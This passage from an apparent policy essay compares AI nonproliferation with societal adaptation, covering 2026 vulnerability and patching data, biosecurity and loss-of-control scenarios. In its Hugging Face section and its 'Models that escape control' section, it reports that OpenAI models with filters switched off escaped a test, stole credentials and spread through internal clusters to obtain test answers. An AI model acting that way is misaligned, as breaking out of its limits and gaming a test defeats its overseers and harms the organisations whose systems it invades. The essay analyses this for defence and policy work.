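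The argument is weaker for biology, because few people need the dangerous ability and a provider could vet them. Wrongly refusing a scientist also does less harm than a pandemic would. But a scheme that accepts only American and European laboratories would leave out scientists in places where new diseases often appear.

Gomes accepts that open weights are dangerous and proposes ways to reduce the danger. One of his proposals is to offer affordable access on monitored computers, so that people with ordinary needs have little reason to go elsewhere. He prefers building controls into chips that could detect what kind of work a chip is doing and block some large jobs. These controls would apply even to people who run downloaded models, whom almost no other measure can reach. But billions of dollars' worth of older chips without these controls are already in use, and a government able to check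 every AI computation could use that power to spy on its citizens.

A restriction drives away more users when it blocks more of what they use the model for. Fable 5's restrictions affected only questions about cybersecurity and biology, so people who used it to write reports or plan lessons had no reason to replace it. The June directive took away the whole model, so every foreign customer needed a replacement.

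## What can be done once a capability is widely available?

Even when anyone can download a model with a dangerous capability, people can make attacks harder to attempt, stop more of them and recover faster from the rest. How well this works depends largely on whether they start before the capability spreads.

### Frontier targets and fixed targets

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes two things a policy can try to control. A frontier target is whichever models are the most advanced at the time, while a fixed-capability target is a specific level of ability, such as enough skill to help a novice hack the US power grid.

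Few organisations can afford to build frontier models. But as costs fall, more people can reach any given level of capability, and a government would have to watch all of them. Toner thinks that something that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later.

Toner compares this to a world in which building a small nuclear weapon takes less uranium every year. At first inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

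A measure that works against one target may not work against another. Export controls on chips, for example, can limit who builds a cluster with hundreds of thousands of them, but they cannot stop someone from running eight at home.

Toner was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who argued in 2025 for AI nonproliferation, modelled on the effort to keep nuclear materials away from terrorists. They wanted governments to track advanced chips, and companies to protect their models' weights from theft and build in safeguards against misuse. Their argument is strongest when applied to terrorists, who may not fear retaliation as a government would and might need to succeed only once to kill very many people.

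Toner agrees that such attacks are likely and that society is not ready for them, and is open to all three measures. The disagreement is about how long they can work. Indefinitely preventing a fixed capability from spreading would require increasing surveillance and become less effective over time. When Toner pressed other supporters of nonproliferation, many wanted something more modest, such as delaying open releases by a year or two. That version is much less contentious, though even one year would be longer than the lag AISI has measured for hacking.

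### What a delay is worth

Toner's adaptation buffer is the time between when people can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do and when that ability is widely available. Delaying wide availability lengthens the buffer. Better forecasts also lengthen it by making it start earlier, and they can come, for instance, from trials that measure how much a model helps novices with dangerous work.

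Suppose the first model with a new hacking ability is ready in month 0. Its provider can keep the ability restricted for five months before a rival publishes an equivalent. Defenders need nine months to respond, and if nobody announces the ability, they take two months to notice it after it becomes public.

| | Ability becomes public | Defenders start | Defenders finish | Time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
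| No gate, no warning | Month 0 | Month 2 | Month 11 | 11 months |
| No gate, immediate warning | Month 0 | Month 0 | Month 9 | 9 months |
| Gate and early warning | Month 5 | Month 0 | Month 9 | 4 months |
| Gate kept secret | Month 5 | Month 7 | Month 16 | 11 months |

The secret gate delays the period of exposure by five months but does not shorten it, because defenders do nothing to prepare during those months. A warning without a gate shortens the exposure by only two months. With both, the exposure lasts for the time defenders need minus the length of the gate. If the gate lasts longer than defenders need, there is no exposure. A good forecast four months before the model was ready would also remove the exposure.

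Defenders can also waste a warning by starting late. In the third row, a three-month delay raises the exposure from four months to seven.

A provider can also warn only some people. If it tells 50 large companies in confidence, those companies are exposed for four months and everyone else for 11, apart from any protection others get from the companies' products. A public announcement lets a water company start checking its backups even if it never gets to use the model.

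The example treats defence as either finished or unfinished, but real defenders can reduce the danger well before month 9 by repairing their most exposed systems first. It also assumes that defenders have the money and staff to use the time.

### Avoiding, defending and recovering

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sets out what defenders could do with that time. It describes a chain in which someone develops a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Gating acts on the first two steps, whereas adaptation takes the spread of the capability as given and acts on the later ones.

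In one example, a criminal uses a model to write emails that trick a company's staff into revealing passwords. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by hiding its staff's contact details (avoidance). It can make the attack less likely to succeed by training staff and limiting who can open sensitive files (defence). It can also keep false documents among the real ones, so that a thief cannot trust what they have stolen (remedy).

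The cyberattack examples below come from Bernardi and colleagues. The biological ones fit other writers' proposals into the same scheme.

| | Cyberattack on a power grid | Attack with a pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | International agreements to trace and prosecute attackers | Screening DNA orders, tracking dangerous materials |
| Defend | AI tools that find and repair flaws, networks for sharing warnings | Stocks of protective equipment, vaccines that work against many pathogens |
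| Remedy | Backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting the grid | Early detection of outbreaks, rapid production of treatments |

None of these layers has to be very good on its own. If avoidance prevents half of the attacks, defence stops half of those that remain, and remedies halve the damage from the rest, total harm falls to an eighth of what it would have been. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because an attacker skilled enough to get past one layer is more likely than average to get past the next.

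In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue for resilience, which they define as the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. Their main argument is that resilience spreads defences widely, whereas nonproliferation relies on a single chokepoint. If someone finds a much cheaper way to train models, nonproliferation could fail everywhere at once, and the damage would be worse if society had not prepared. Good backups, by contrast, make a hospital safer regardless of which AI model an attacker uses, or whether they use one at all.

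One precedent is the early internet, when worms caused billions of dollars in damage and 15-year-olds could knock large shopping sites offline. Companies responded by paying people who reported flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, and getting better at patching. Governments did not restrict computers. Automated tools that find flaws faster than any human have been free for years, and they came to be used mainly for defense because defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing.

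The precedent is only partly reassuring because those tools look for flaws, whereas the models in AISI's tests carried out whole attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI could again give attackers the upper hand for a while, and that restricting access might help in the short run. They also understand why governments neglect resilience, which requires legislatures, agencies, companies and hospitals to do their parts over several years, while a president can restrict a company with one order. Although resilience doesn't depend on every provider cooperating, as nonproliferation does, it still fails in places where nobody does the work.

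They accept some restrictions, but think a restriction needs more justification if it acts before any harm has occurred, burdens people who would not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The US government's June shutdown of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 did all three. Testing a model before release and warning defenders are far less restrictive, and both fit this approach if someone uses the extra time.

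### Patching in 2026

Software makers repaired flaws on an unprecedented scale in 2026. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) tracks the CVE catalogue, a public list of known flaws. The catalogue gained 4,275 entries in January and 17,223 in November. It gained about 106,000 over those 11 months, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025. In November, 46% of new entries were rated high or critical, slightly more than a year earlier, so the increase did not come mainly from trivial bugs.

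AI was probably the main cause of the increase in CVE entries. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, quotes Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, who attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI. Only about 0.5% of the year's entries came from Anthropic's programme. Many other companies and researchers used their own AI tools to find flaws, which suggests that much of the defensive work did not depend on access to Mythos.

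Microsoft released about 100 patches in a normal month in late 2025. *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026) reports more than 1,400 in October 2026 and 1,093 in November. Microsoft says AI helped find and fix so many vulnerabilities.

The flaws that attackers use are a small part of this total. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted the flaws for which evidence of real attacks first appeared between January and June.

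| Measure | Earlier | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Newly exploited flaws | About 450 in the second half of 2025 | 495 |
| Ratio to newly published flaws | 2.7% in the second half of 2023 | 1.4% |
| Exploited within 31 days of publication | 194 in the 2025 comparison | About 200 |
| Exploited on or before the day of publication | 28.9% in 2025 | 23.4% |
| Median time from publication to known exploitation | 120 days in 2025 | 80 days |

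The falling ratio means that defenders found flaws faster than attackers began to use them. The number of exploited flaws still rose by 10%, so the lower ratio does not mean that the danger fell. Attackers also got faster. An organisation that took 80 days to install every patch would have been too late for half of the exploited flaws in its software.

The ratio is also less reassuring later in the year. Cornelißen reports that it was still about 1.4% in mid-November, when VulnCheck's count of published flaws passed 100,000. If that figure was current and covered the year to date, attackers had begun to exploit about 1,400 flaws, roughly 900 of them since June. The number of newly exploited flaws per month would then have more than doubled since the first half of the year.

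Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery. Woollacott's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports that Google put the growth in exploitation at almost 100%. VulnCheck's less alarming figures for January to June may therefore reflect conditions that no longer held by autumn.

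#### Who installs the patches

Microsoft's totals show how many flaws it patched, but not how many hospitals installed the patches. A hospital may have to test each update to make sure it does not break a scanner or a records system, so ten times as many patches means much more testing.

Defenders can start by patching the flaws attackers are already using. Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti told Krebs that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had added only 217 flaws to its list of exploited flaws by early November, out of some 95,000 published that year. About 40% were in operating systems, browsers and similar software, which organisations can patch quickly. Another 44% were in remote-access tools, IT management tools and devices at the edge of a network, which are exposed to the internet and often have privileged access to everything behind them.

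CISA's list of known exploited flaws is too short to rely on alone. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck's decoy computers recorded attacks on 61 newly exploited flaws, only 12 of which were on the list. The list also can't protect the first victims, since attackers were already using almost a quarter of the exploited flaws by the day the flaws were published.

The US government sets very different deadlines for fixing software flaws. Under CISA's new rules, federal agencies must patch some of the most dangerous flaws within three days. For an Outlook flaw that attackers were already using, CISA gave agencies until the end of November, nearly three weeks after Microsoft published the patch. Greig (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row* that a researcher had found this flaw with Anthropic's Claude.

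Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as the places most at risk. These organisations need money and staff more than they need help finding more security flaws. Large software companies can help by installing updates automatically, but this does not help a hospital whose old equipment no longer receives updates.

### How Hugging Face used an open model

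Open models can also help defenders, as Hugging Face found in July 2026 when OpenAI's models broke into its systems during a test. The models used a malicious dataset to run code on one of Hugging Face's machines, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. At the time, Hugging Face knew only that the attacker was an autonomous AI agent.

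Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's AI tools for sorting security alerts first flagged the intrusion. The company then tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions with leading closed models, which it accessed through their APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands, so the company ran Zhipu AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead.

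GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face's team reconstruct the order of events, identify which credentials the intruders had accessed, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. The analysis also kept the stolen credentials in the log on the company's own systems.

GLM-5.2's confirmed role was investigating the attack after it was detected. In a press report, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model to battle*, Forlini (2026) writes that GLM-5.2 also detected the attack, but Hugging Face does not name the model that did.

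Even so, the case is good evidence that a defender can use a model weaker than the attacker. According to OpenAI (2026), the intruders included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Both were far stronger at hacking than GLM-5.2. Hugging Face did not need a model that could match them, because it had a record of what they had done and needed help reading it, and it could shut them out by revoking credentials and rebuilding machines.

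The case is weaker evidence that open models can prevent attacks. The intruders had already reached internal data when Hugging Face noticed them, and the company is much better equipped than most victims. It specialises in hosting AI models and has the staff and computers to run a large one at short notice, unlike a school with one IT technician.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that defenders need open models because they can use them without anyone's permission. His business depends on open models, but his argument has some merit, because a company under attack cannot wait several days for a provider to approve its application. David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, went further and said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform freely.

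The incident does not support that conclusion, because the models that broke in had reduced refusals and OpenAI had switched off its usual filters for the test. Hugging Face also said that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

Vetted access could solve part of the same problem. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme after the attack. If Hugging Face had joined earlier, the closed models might have accepted its log. It would still have had to send the attacker's data and some of its own credentials to an outside company.

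GLM-5.2 can help both defenders and attackers. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), the security company Graphistry calls GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it would recommend for advanced security work. Travis Lanham of the security firm Armadin warns that the model can also help intruders move through a network and combine exploits. Whether its release has helped defenders more than attackers depends on how many of each use it, which nobody has counted.

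### Biology

A biological attack requires materials, equipment and practical skill, and Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments can intervene at these points without controlling AI. They suggest better screening of orders to companies that make biological materials, tracking dangerous substances, and paying trusted experts to look for gaps in the controls by trying to get past them.

A company that makes DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. Such screening works just as well whether the customer's instructions came from an open-weight model, a textbook or a former scientist. But a buyer may look for a supplier that does not screen, or split an order between several suppliers so that no single piece looks dangerous. Screening is therefore much stronger if all suppliers do it and can compare suspicious orders.

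How much these obstacles protect people depends on which of them AI can remove. Suppose a novice has to complete five steps and has a 50% chance of success at each, so the chance of completing all five is about 3%. If a model makes one step certain, for instance by writing a perfect plan, the overall chance rises only to 6%. If the model instead raises the chance at every step to 80% by helping to correct mistakes in the laboratory, the overall chance rises to 33%.

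The best test of this so far is the 153-person laboratory trial that CSIS described, because it included the practical obstacles. Access to mid-2025 models made no significant difference in that trial.

That result still does not rule out an important effect, because a small trial can miss even a large relative effect when few people succeed. Suppose the trial had two groups of about 76 people, and four people in the group without a model finished the work. If the models had doubled the success rate, eight would have finished in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial also cannot show what later models might do.

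Governments may have to act before the evidence is clear, because vaccines, stockpiles and disease monitoring take so long to prepare. If a country needed three years to prepare and providers restricted access to a capability for five months, the country would be exposed for 31 months after the restriction ended, even if it had been warned at the start. The same five months could be long enough to fully repair a browser flaw.

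Toner thought in 2025 that this buffer had already begun. OpenAI had just written that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The laboratory trial later gave some reason to think that the warning was early, but a three-year programme needs an early warning. Much of the spending would be useful even if the danger from AI turned out to be small, since masks and disease monitoring also work against natural outbreaks.

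### When the buffer is too short

Toner does not promise that adaptation will prevent a catastrophe. Defences may take longer to build than expected, or several new dangers may arrive close together. If a new dangerous capability appeared every three months and each took nine months to deal with, defenders would always be working on three at once, probably with the same staff.

A buffer can also disappear after the weights are public. One reader of *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* gives the example of Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and came out in July 2024. In early 2025, researchers published a set of 1,000 worked examples that could cheaply teach such a model to reason at length before answering. Nobody could have done this when Meta released the model. If a similar discovery made old models much better at hacking, everyone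 who had already downloaded one could use the discovery immediately, and no provider could delay them.

Wide availability favours general preparations over defences against one predicted attack. A tested backup, for example, helps a hospital recover from an attack that nobody foresaw. It would help much less if attackers struck hundreds of hospitals in the same week and the few specialists who restore hospital systems could not reach them all.

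### Models that escape control

Toner applies the argument for adaptation only to misuse. People have a lot of experience with criminals who get hold of new tools, but none with machines more capable than themselves.

Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to one gradual danger of this kind, in which companies, governments and armies may hand over important decisions to AI because it seems more efficient, until nobody can oversee it effectively. To avoid this, a law could limit automation in some fields until the systems have proved trustworthy. As a defence, institutions could require human approval for the most serious decisions and audit the rest. As a remedy, a government could remove an AI system from a position where it was doing harm. All of these measures depend on people noticing the problem while they still have the power to act.

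A model that escapes and works against people would be harder to deal with. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, an essay from early 2025, questions a belief its author heard from several researchers, that the danger would appear first in a leading company's closed model, in time for the world to stop the release of similar open ones. The company might not report what it saw. Researchers have not agreed on what evidence would be serious enough to act on. Other companies might publish anyway, and governments have made no commitment to stop them.

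The July incident partly tests this. OpenAI reported that its models had escaped, but only after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion. Open releases continued after the report, and Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights before the end of the month. Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than the escaped models, so its release does not prove that companies would ignore a more direct warning.

People can also give up control of an AI deliberately. In 2023 an anonymous developer built an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It did no serious damage, but it shows that at least one person was willing to try. A provider's precautions do little if someone downloads the model, removes the precautions and gives it such a goal.

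One researcher replied to the essay that the world would still be better off if the most powerful developers had their models under control, because those models could defend against the others and compete with them for resources. This is similar to using the best AI to find flaws before criminals do, but it depends on the strongest models being trustworthy, and in July the strongest models were the intruders.

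Hugging Face contained the intruders with people, ordinary security measures and weaker AI, but the intruders were only trying to get the answers to a test. OpenAI could also deactivate the unreleased model afterwards because it held the weights. If the intruder had been an open-weight model, Hugging Face could have removed it from its own machines, but nobody could have switched off every other copy.

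Another reply to the essay points out that publishing weights does not give anyone the computing power to use them on a large scale. A terrorist who wants one set of instructions needs very little, but running thousands of agents at once takes a great deal. An escaped model as large as Kimi K3 would need powerful machines, and a cloud company might notice the unexplained use and shut it down. A smaller model with the same abilities would be much harder to detect.
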